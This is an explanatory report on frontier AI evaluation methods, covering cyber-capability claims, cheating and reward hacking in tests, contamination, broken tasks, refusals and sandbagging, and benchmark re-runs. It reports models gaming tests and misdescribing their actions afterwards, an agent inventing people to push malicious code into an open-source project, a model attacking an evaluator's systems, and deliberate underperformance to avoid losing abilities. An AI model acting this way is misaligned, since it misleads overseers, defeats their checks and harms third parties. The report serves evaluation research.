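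The test conditions also differ from those an ordinary customer has. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later explained that its cyber tests normally allowed internet access and ran with the developer's cyber filters switched off. This practice let models take unsanctioned actions. AISI recorded 19 in July, of which 17 involved Anthropic's later model Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer, but a human rejected the code.

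AISI has also found that every model it tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat, so a completed task is good evidence only after someone has checked how the model completed it.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Some critics dismissed the restricted release as a publicity stunt. Others accepted that the model was good but doubted it was much better than its rivals. Much of the argument had mixed up finding flaws in software with exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's June 2026 review is useful because it separates the two.

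Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development. On Epoch AI's index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI traced much of the jump to four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on the first three tests. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choosing on 21. On ExploitGym's 898 flaws, it succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop, measures simulated thefts from financial programs on a blockchain.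 The researchers who built ExploitBench checked Anthropic's transcripts, and automatic scoring leaves little room for generous marking, so there is no particular reason to distrust these results. But an outsider ran the model on only one of the four tests, AISI's ranges.

AISI also found a large improvement over earlier models, using private tasks that Anthropic had not written. It tested competitors' models on the same range, whereas the CyberGym and Firefox comparisons in Anthropic's system card were with other Claude models. It also tested long attacks across a network, which a benchmark of single flaws can't measure. UK AISI / CAISI later reported that the most capable models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, very close to the figure Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview.

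AISI's tests provided much less evidence about the model's ability to find unknown flaws, which was the most alarming part of Anthropic's claim. The designers of a range plant its weaknesses, and finding those is a different task from finding a flaw that Firefox's maintainers have missed for years.

The sceptics have a better case here. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is very heavily checked software, it found one minor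 flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been too. Its advantage over them was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That saves defenders a good deal of work, but it is a smaller advantage than Anthropic claimed.

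Some of the people who argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview were using results from the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely affect the scores.

*AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) used AISI's data to make a different case. It noted that Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend in capture-the-flag tasks and that several companies' models had been improving for over a year. That was a fair reading in April, when AISI also described the improvement on those tasks as continued progress. It became harder to defend in May, when AISI reported that both the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend.

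Bowley also calculated that a human expert would complete The Last Ones more cheaply, faster and more reliably. Bowley was right about reliability, since the model failed seven times out of ten, but the claim about cost is doubtful. AISI later put the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would make a run about $425. Each success would then cost about $1,400 if the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, or about $700 if it succeeded in six. AISI estimates that the task would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. All of these figures are rough.

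The security firm XBOW, which tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, raised a stronger objection about cost. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and XBOW called it a major advance. But an agent using GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money when XBOW gave it more time. That gives companies choosing a security tool a good reason to consider alternatives to Mythos. It is less reassuring about risk, because a determined attacker might not need Mythos either.

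## Checking whether a score means what it seems

A model can pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to test, or fail a task it could have done. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators lists the main ways this happens. Reward hacking and contamination make a score too high, refusals and sandbagging make it too low, and a broken task can do either. OpenAI wants evaluators to look for these problems in every assessment, which seems right because a new model may find a shortcut that older models missed.

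### Reward hacking

In April 2026, METR published a time horizon for GPT-5.4. The estimate was about 13 hours with every pass counted. Human reviewers then found that some passes relied on reward-hacking shortcuts. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If time horizons double about every four months, the difference is equivalent to more than four months of AI progress.

METR looks for such runs by searching the transcripts with language models and keywords, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review each flagged run and decide its score.

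There is more than one way to correct a score once the cheating runs are known. Suppose a model makes N attempts, of which S are honest successes and C are successes by cheating. The evaluator could report any of these:

- (S + C) / N, which counts cheating as success
- S / N, which counts it as failure
- S / (N − C), which leaves the cheating runs out

With 100 attempts, 40 honest successes and 20 successes by cheating, the success rate is 60%, 40% or 50%.

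METR normally counts cheating as failure. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it published the result of all three methods.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same simple harness.

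Each treatment rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. That is a strict standard for a developer that wants a high score, but a lenient one in a risk test, where a low score is the reassuring result. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have succeeded about as often as it did in its honest attempts, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. In METR's case, leaving the runs out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

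METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion was reasonable, but METR, the outside evaluator, had to rely on the model's developer, OpenAI, for those scores.

### How often models cheat

AISI studied cheating in its capture-the-flag cyber tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which it published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model monitor read the full record of each run and flagged any attempts it found. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so AISI treats the cheating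 rates it measured as lower bounds.

There were 475 runs for each of five models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the standard errors would be between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points. Chance could then easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suspects the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

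Most of these attempts to cheat may not have affected a score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, none of its published results counts a success that a model got by cheating. It can't rule out that its reviewers missed a case.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit it, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they mentioned the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any about the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model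 did as well as what it wrote about it.

For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which CAISI published in late 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's old test records for runs in which a model had succeeded by cheating. They found this in at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, models used leaked solutions in at least 0.1% of the records and gamed the automatic scorer in 0.2%. Cheating succeeded in 4.8% of the records for an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws.

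CAISI's percentages are much lower than AISI's, but the two aren't directly comparable because AISI counted every attempt to cheat, CAISI counted only the successful ones, and CAISI's models were older. In CAISI's records, cheating barely changed the average score on most of these benchmarks, although 4.8% would be enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Definitions of cheating also differ. For CAISI, a run is cheating if it exploits a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the task works in practice. NIST's *Background* explains that this applies regardless of the model's intent or whether it broke an explicit rule. This is the right definition for someone who wants a valid score. It also accounts for the unfairness to a model that scores lower because it does the task as intended.

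*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), sets a stricter standard. A confirmed violation requires evidence that the model used a concrete shortcut, that it chose to do so deliberately, and that the shortcut was connected with the grade. A pass that lacks some of this evidence but still doesn't show the intended skill counts as "unearned". The researchers audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of real software problems, Claude Opus 4.7 had confirmed violations on 24% of the tasks in the comparison and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. For OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

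Newer models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 had violations on 4 of 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Counting only passed tasks could exaggerate the improvement, because a model that gives up a shortcut may fail the task and drop out of the count. The researchers checked this for Anthropic's models and found that Fable 5 still had violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, so the selection of tasks explains little of the drop in violations. But they had not given every model the same access to the internet or to the old solutions, and they don't credit the improvement to better alignment.

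The newest models also did better in Gray Swan's tests in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of trials and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In September, *CheatBench* (2026) had still found that frontier models were highly prone to cheating. It warns that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities to cheat planted in that benchmark.

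How often models cheat depends heavily on the opportunities a test gives them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 82.5% of submissions to be reward hacking on one type of task and 16.3% on another. Warning the models about validity in the prompt lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated on questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but auditors flagged most runs on a different benchmark. A cheating rate therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular test, and a low rate on one test is no reason to skip reading the transcripts from another.

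### Reading transcripts and changing the rules

Cheating can be too rare for spot checks to catch, and long runs take people a long time to read. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre uses language models to review runs first. It deliberately set the first reviewer models to flag too many runs, because staff can dismiss a false alarm but can't examine a run that was never flagged. It then refined its criteria by looking at cases where several reviewer models disagreed. The reviewer models became more reliable once CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, because they could then detect when a model had solved the task a different way.

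Part of the problem was CAISI's own instructions. On CVE-Bench, it had told models not to look up more information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download and inspect the program's source code. A model that obeyed would have been at a disadvantage against one that didn't. CAISI now allows the download but forbids looking up published analyses of the flaw. It also states that a model will fail if it produces the required outcome in some other way.

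If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs by hand. If they are common, the scoring system can check each run and automatically fail those with violations. Removing the opportunity to cheat beforehand takes less effort but makes the tests less realistic. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access and limits access in cyber tests to software installation and a few approved websites. AISI allows internet access in its cyber tests, so its staff have more possible cheating to check.

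### Contamination

Contamination can happen during a test as well as in training. Scale AI found that models with search tools were looking up the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked the models' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST.

Blocking a site is a clean experiment because the model and the questions stay the same, but the result is still approximate. Some of the drop in the score could come from losing legitimate material on the site, while copies of the answers elsewhere on the web would make the measured effect too small.

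An evaluator can't block answers that a model learned in training. OpenAI recommends checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. A model that gives a detail found only in the original solution has almost certainly seen that solution. Failure to reproduce such details is weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model may benefit from something it saw in training without being able to recite it.

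New tasks provide a better check. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses software flaws that have been public for some time. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another version of the benchmark using flaws from the previous three months.

A lower score on fresh tasks doesn't prove contamination, because the new tasks may be harder. The evaluator needs a second model for comparison. Suppose model A's score falls from 80% on the old tasks to 60% on the new ones, while model B, whose training ended before anyone published either set, falls from 50% to 45%. The new tasks then look about 5 points harder, and the other 15 points of A's drop may come from contamination. This is a rough estimate, since the extra difficulty may not affect both models equally.

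Public tasks don't stay new for long, so evaluators also keep tasks private, but this protection is incomplete. *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST, the source of most of METR's tasks between a minute and 16 hours long, has published descriptions of each task. A developer could train its model on the same kinds of problems, such as cybersecurity contests, and raise the model's time horizon without seeing the answers. METR could publish less, but readers would then know less about what the time horizon measures.

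If only a few questions are contaminated, the evaluator can drop them and recalculate the score, but a benchmark that has leaked in full must be replaced.

### Broken tasks

Some tasks are impossible to pass honestly because the official answer is wrong, a file is missing, or the scorer requires a detail that the instructions left out. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are like this, a perfect and honest model scores 95%, so a higher score should make the evaluator suspicious. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks to test for cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

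AISI came across the same effect by accident when it misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. One model kept trying and eventually attempted to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. This was a serious finding about the model's behaviour, even though the task couldn't measure its skill.

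Sometimes the evaluator can't run every task. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A model's score on all 500 could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points depending on how it would have done on the missing 23, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

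Other faults raise scores. In SWE-bench, a model is supposed to work on a software project's code as it was before someone fixed the problem. Each project comes with a history of its changes, and in some set-ups this history also contained later changes, including the official fix, which some models read. A relatively small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench in this way. An outside developer noticed the fault after the score had already attracted a good deal of attention.

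The obvious repair is to delete the later history. Luo and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Pro, which had the same fault. On one task, their repair blocked the route a model had used, and the model's commands no longer worked when replayed. But a readable copy of the hidden test was still elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. After they removed the copy, none of the new attempts reached the protected material. They advise running fresh attempts after every repair and auditing the new passes as strictly as the old ones. They tried the full procedure on only three tasks.

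Repairing a task can also make it harder. In one case, three models had completed a robotics task by downloading a description of the robot. With internet access blocked, each model got three attempts, and only Fable 5 succeeded, once. The new result is more accurate, but it can't be compared fairly with scores from before the repair, so the evaluator has to run the older models again.

An evaluator looking for broken tasks should inspect the tasks a model passed as well as those it failed, and remove any broken task from every model's score. Removing only the broken tasks that a model failed would raise its score and leave in the tasks it passed only because they were faulty.

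### Refusals

If a model refuses a task, a capability test records a failure even if the model could have done it. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised.

Suppose a model is asked 200 questions about dangerous chemistry, refuses 80 and answers 60 correctly. It has answered 30% of all the questions correctly, and 50% of those it attempted. Neither percentage is a good estimate of its ability, because the questions it refused were probably the most dangerous and may have been harder or easier than the rest. Its score without refusals must lie between 30% and 70%, depending on how many of the 80 refused questions it would have answered correctly.

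How to count refusals depends on what the test is for. In a test of safeguards, refusing a harmful request is a success. In a comparison of products, refusals of ordinary tasks can fairly count as failures, since the customer got no answer. In a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal is missing data. The best correction is to repeat the test on a helpful-only model with the developer's filters off, as AISI does in its cyber tests. An evaluator without that access can only report the range of possible scores.

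A model may refuse by giving a vague answer or stopping halfway, and an automatic scorer will mark that as an ordinary mistake. To find these refusals, too, someone has to read the transcripts.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, so it is harder to correct than the other faults. Apollo Research tests for it by comparing a model's results when it has a reason to do badly with its results when it doesn't. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having abilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal.

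According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's view at the end of 2025 was that models could sandbag when prompted to, but that there was no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. This may be compatible with Apollo's result, because Apollo found that the goals in the system prompt strongly influenced GPT-5's deceptive behaviour, so it is debatable how spontaneous the sandbagging was.

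GPT-5.5 passed the same sort of test in April 2026, answering 99.6% of the questions on the main task correctly. However, its reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 52% of the samples and in none from the comparison condition. Apollo had added a threat to create a motive, and this apparently also revealed to the model that it was being tested.

A sandbagging model might underperform when it believes the threat but answer properly whenever it suspects a test. If GPT-5.5 were such a model and suspected a test only in the 52% of samples where it wrote that it did, it should have done badly in many of the other 48%. Even if all its mistakes fell in that 48%, it got less than 1% of those samples wrong, which is fairly good evidence against this kind of sandbagging. But the result is almost no evidence against a model that suspected a test every time and wrote it down only about half the time,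 because its answers would look exactly like the ones Apollo saw.

Newer models still show awareness of being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure may come from a different mix of tests, so it doesn't show that awareness has fallen since GPT-5.5. Forkast also reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 tried to work out what the evaluators wanted, and in about 70% of these samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring. A model that misunderstands the test may adjust its behaviour in the wrong direction, so an evaluator can't assume that an aware model will look better behaved than it is.

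In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra seemed much better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would attack something outside the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

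METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had evidently been able to notice. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret, though it would be unreasonable to treat every improvement as a sign of concealment. METR argues that a conventional test before release can't settle the matter and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

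Evaluators have no formula for correcting a score that a model may have lowered deliberately. They can make the test more realistic, or train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Otherwise they can report signs that the model knew it was being tested alongside the score, as Apollo did, and let readers discount the score accordingly.

### Who decides which runs count

Excluding a few runs can halve a score, so it matters who decides which runs to exclude. The developer is badly placed to decide alone, because it gains from high benchmark scores and low risk scores. An outside evaluator has less at stake but can still make mistakes.

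Luo and colleagues give some idea of how much honest reviewers can differ. Two of them independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or reward hacking, and agreed on 31. When they only had to decide whether a pass was legitimate, they agreed on 34, or 87%. That sounds high, but two people who both give most runs the same label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

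Here κ was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83% of the runs. One reviewer was consistently harsher than the other, so scores on a benchmark with a single reviewer could be higher or lower depending on who that reviewer was. The automatic judges matched the human verdict on all 31 runs where the two reviewers agreed, but those were presumably the easier cases.

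It is probably fairest for the evaluator to set the rules before seeing any scores and to have at least two people apply them without knowing which model produced each run. The developer may know of an innocent explanation, so it should be able to contest decisions, but not make them. When the rules still leave room for doubt, the evaluator can publish the score under each way of treating the doubtful runs, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. These steps take time, and AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave outside evaluators too little of it for the checks that a high-confidence result requires.

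Readers can't judge any of these decisions from the final score, nor can evaluators from the model's answers alone. Both need the full transcripts, including the commands the model ran, the output and, where possible, the model's reasoning. The SWE-bench leaderboard keeps such records for the entries it lists, so when the fault in the repository history was discovered, outsiders could work out which published results it had affected.

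Publishing every transcript would give away a private test, so CAISI suggests releasing a representative sample of tasks and holding back the rest, or at least describing the settings and how the evaluator looked for cheating. CAISI itself learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been allowing access.

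## Re-running a public benchmark

To re-run a benchmark, a tester sends the questions to the model, counts the correct answers and compares the total with the developer's. Before sending the first question, testers such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize have to make a series of choices, most of which can change the score.

### The choices behind a score

The tester first specifies exactly which model to run. Developers sometimes release a new version under an old name, so Epoch AI treats versions of GPT-4o from different days as separate models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Most current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much they think before answering. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the same harness depending on this setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's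 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Next the tester needs a company to run the model on its servers. For a closed model this is usually the developer, but many companies host open-weight models. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and changed nothing else. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. Requests for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached one host without the reasoning setting, so the model did equally well whether it was set to "low", "medium" or "high".

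Hosts had more trouble with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with an established model. This is a problem because readers most want independent scores when a model is new. The developer's own service is the obvious reference, but it often has weaker guarantees about data, so a tester with private questions may prefer to avoid it.

The tester also picks an interface for sending requests, a prompt, a temperature and, for tasks that involve tools, a harness. Epoch AI collected or measured the effects of several of these choices.

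| Choice | Benchmark | Model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss | Averages from 74% to 80% |
| Interface | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's models | Up to 3 points |
| Interface | tau-bench (simulated customer service) | MiniMax's model | 23 points |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15 points |

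The differences in the first row are small enough to be due to chance. Popular software libraries word the GPQA Diamond prompt differently and set the default temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1, but these differences seem to have little effect on a modern reasoning model's score. The interface figures come from OpenAI and MiniMax, which both want customers to use their preferred interface. Epoch AI lists the older of OpenAI's two interfaces in its settings, so its scores for OpenAI's models may be slightly low.

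Testers and hosts also set different token limits. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but some hosts stop it sooner. Artificial Analysis sets the limit for reasoning models at the highest their developers allow, and for other models at 16,384 tokens. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes a model submit its answer after 660,000 tokens and ends the attempt at a million.

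Finally, the scoring rule can change a model's score. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% under this rule, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. If Artificial Analysis's software can't find an answer in the requested format, it tries other patterns, such as a letter at the end of the response. A model that gives correct answers in the wrong format would therefore score higher with Artificial Analysis than with Epoch AI.

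Coding benchmarks have similar problems. Artificial Analysis used to give each program in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 60 seconds to run, so some correct but slow programs failed. In September 2026 it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results.

After the run, the tester publishes enough for others to find such mistakes. Epoch AI puts its logs online but blocks bots from reading them, so that the questions don't end up in training data. ARC Prize publishes models' answers to its public tasks and replays of their ARC-AGI-3 games.

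### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A developer's complaint revealed the largest effect of a harness in this area. ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

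ARC Prize chose a plain harness as its standard so that it could compare models from different developers on equal terms. It now also reports results from a second harness, which uses the developer's own memory features. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the hidden games was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the second. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% in the second harness.

The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, where these memory features are on, but only the lower score can be fairly compared with that of a model ARC Prize has tested only in the standard harness. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness, and the news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done so too. This comparison exaggerated an improvement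 that was already large in the standard harness alone, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

### How much repeated runs help

Repeated runs average out the chance in a model's answers but not the chance in which questions the benchmark contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of chance. With n questions and K runs, the standard error is

standard error = √( (V + W/K) / n )

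V is the variance across questions in the model's chance of answering correctly. W is the variance in its score between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions. Running each question more times reduces only W/K.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. On a benchmark with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, the errors in percentage points would be as follows:

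| Runs | Standard error | Part due to the model's answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 0 |

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which costs 16 times as much as a single run and reduces the error by about 40%. A tester could get the same precision by asking 528 questions once. Running the benchmark more than 16 times would barely reduce the error further.

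The last column applies to checking a developer's score, because both testers use the same questions. If each ran the benchmark 16 times with the same settings, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about one point, and a gap of more than two points would need an explanation. If the developer ran it only once, the standard error would stay near three points however many times the outsider repeated the test. A score is therefore harder to check when the developer doesn't disclose the number of runs.

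Epoch AI draws its error bars one standard error either side of the score. A reader used to 95% intervals should roughly double them.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make the model give nearly the same answer every time. In a simple true-or-false example, the model then always gets a question right if it would have been right 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right 40% of the time. This triples V, the variance in expected scores between questions. The total variance is as large as that of a single run at the normal temperature, and repeating the test no longer reduces it.

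Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. This may also matter for AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's index. Its 91 office tasks come from only four scenarios, and each model does each task once.

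Benchmark questions aren't always chosen at random. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, used six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select difficult questions. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the six models' scores with those of other models, because the test may be biased against the six. Repeated runs would not correct such a bias.

### Questions that developers can't see

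An outsider who repeats a developer's test on public questions also repeats any contamination in it. ARC Prize therefore verifies scores only on hidden tasks. Its second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has a "semi-private" set and a private set of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize tests models for its main leaderboard on the semi-private set, which it has to send to the companies that run the models. Very few people have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its prize competition.

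ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the semi-private tasks, but it accepts that some may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. The gap also narrows when a model can solve nearly every task, so this sign of leakage is less useful at scores like Astra's.

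A public score is not enough, as early ARC-AGI results show. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that in 2024 a program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, while Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%. The public tasks in that version of the benchmark were easier, which probably explains part of both gaps.

Outside researchers can also submit systems, though ARC Prize verifies only a few. They must publish the full solution, which has to run from a single notebook in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize reviews the code, swaps in the hidden tasks and runs it. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

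The 3-point limit looks too strict, because an honest submission could easily fail it by chance. A score near 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and ARC Prize doesn't average over several runs.

ARC Prize tests commercial services for its main leaderboard only if they bring in more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with so many customers is under pressure to build a generally useful model rather than one tuned to a single test. This is plausible, but the rule leaves smaller companies with a score that nobody has verified.

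Epoch AI withholds part of FrontierMath from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. In the first version, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the easier Tiers 1–3, but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups. In Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is somewhat reassuring, because training on the problems should have had the opposite effect. But Tiers 1–3 had only 53 held-back solutions, too few to reliably detect an unfair advantage of 10 points.

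Published work can also contain the answer to a problem that a benchmark keeps private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

### The revision of FrontierMath

Hiding the questions doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Two testers who mark against the same faulty key can agree perfectly and both be wrong, so a re-run by itself is unlikely to reveal the errors.

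In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The second version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. The changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems and left 338.

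All scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, and infers that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong.

The arithmetic roughly supports this. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the old Tier 4 at 40%. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a perfect model would have scored 60%, and GPT-5.5's 35% would mean it solved about 58% of the sound problems. The remaining 14 points could be due to chance, since Tier 4 is so small, or to differences between the two runs.

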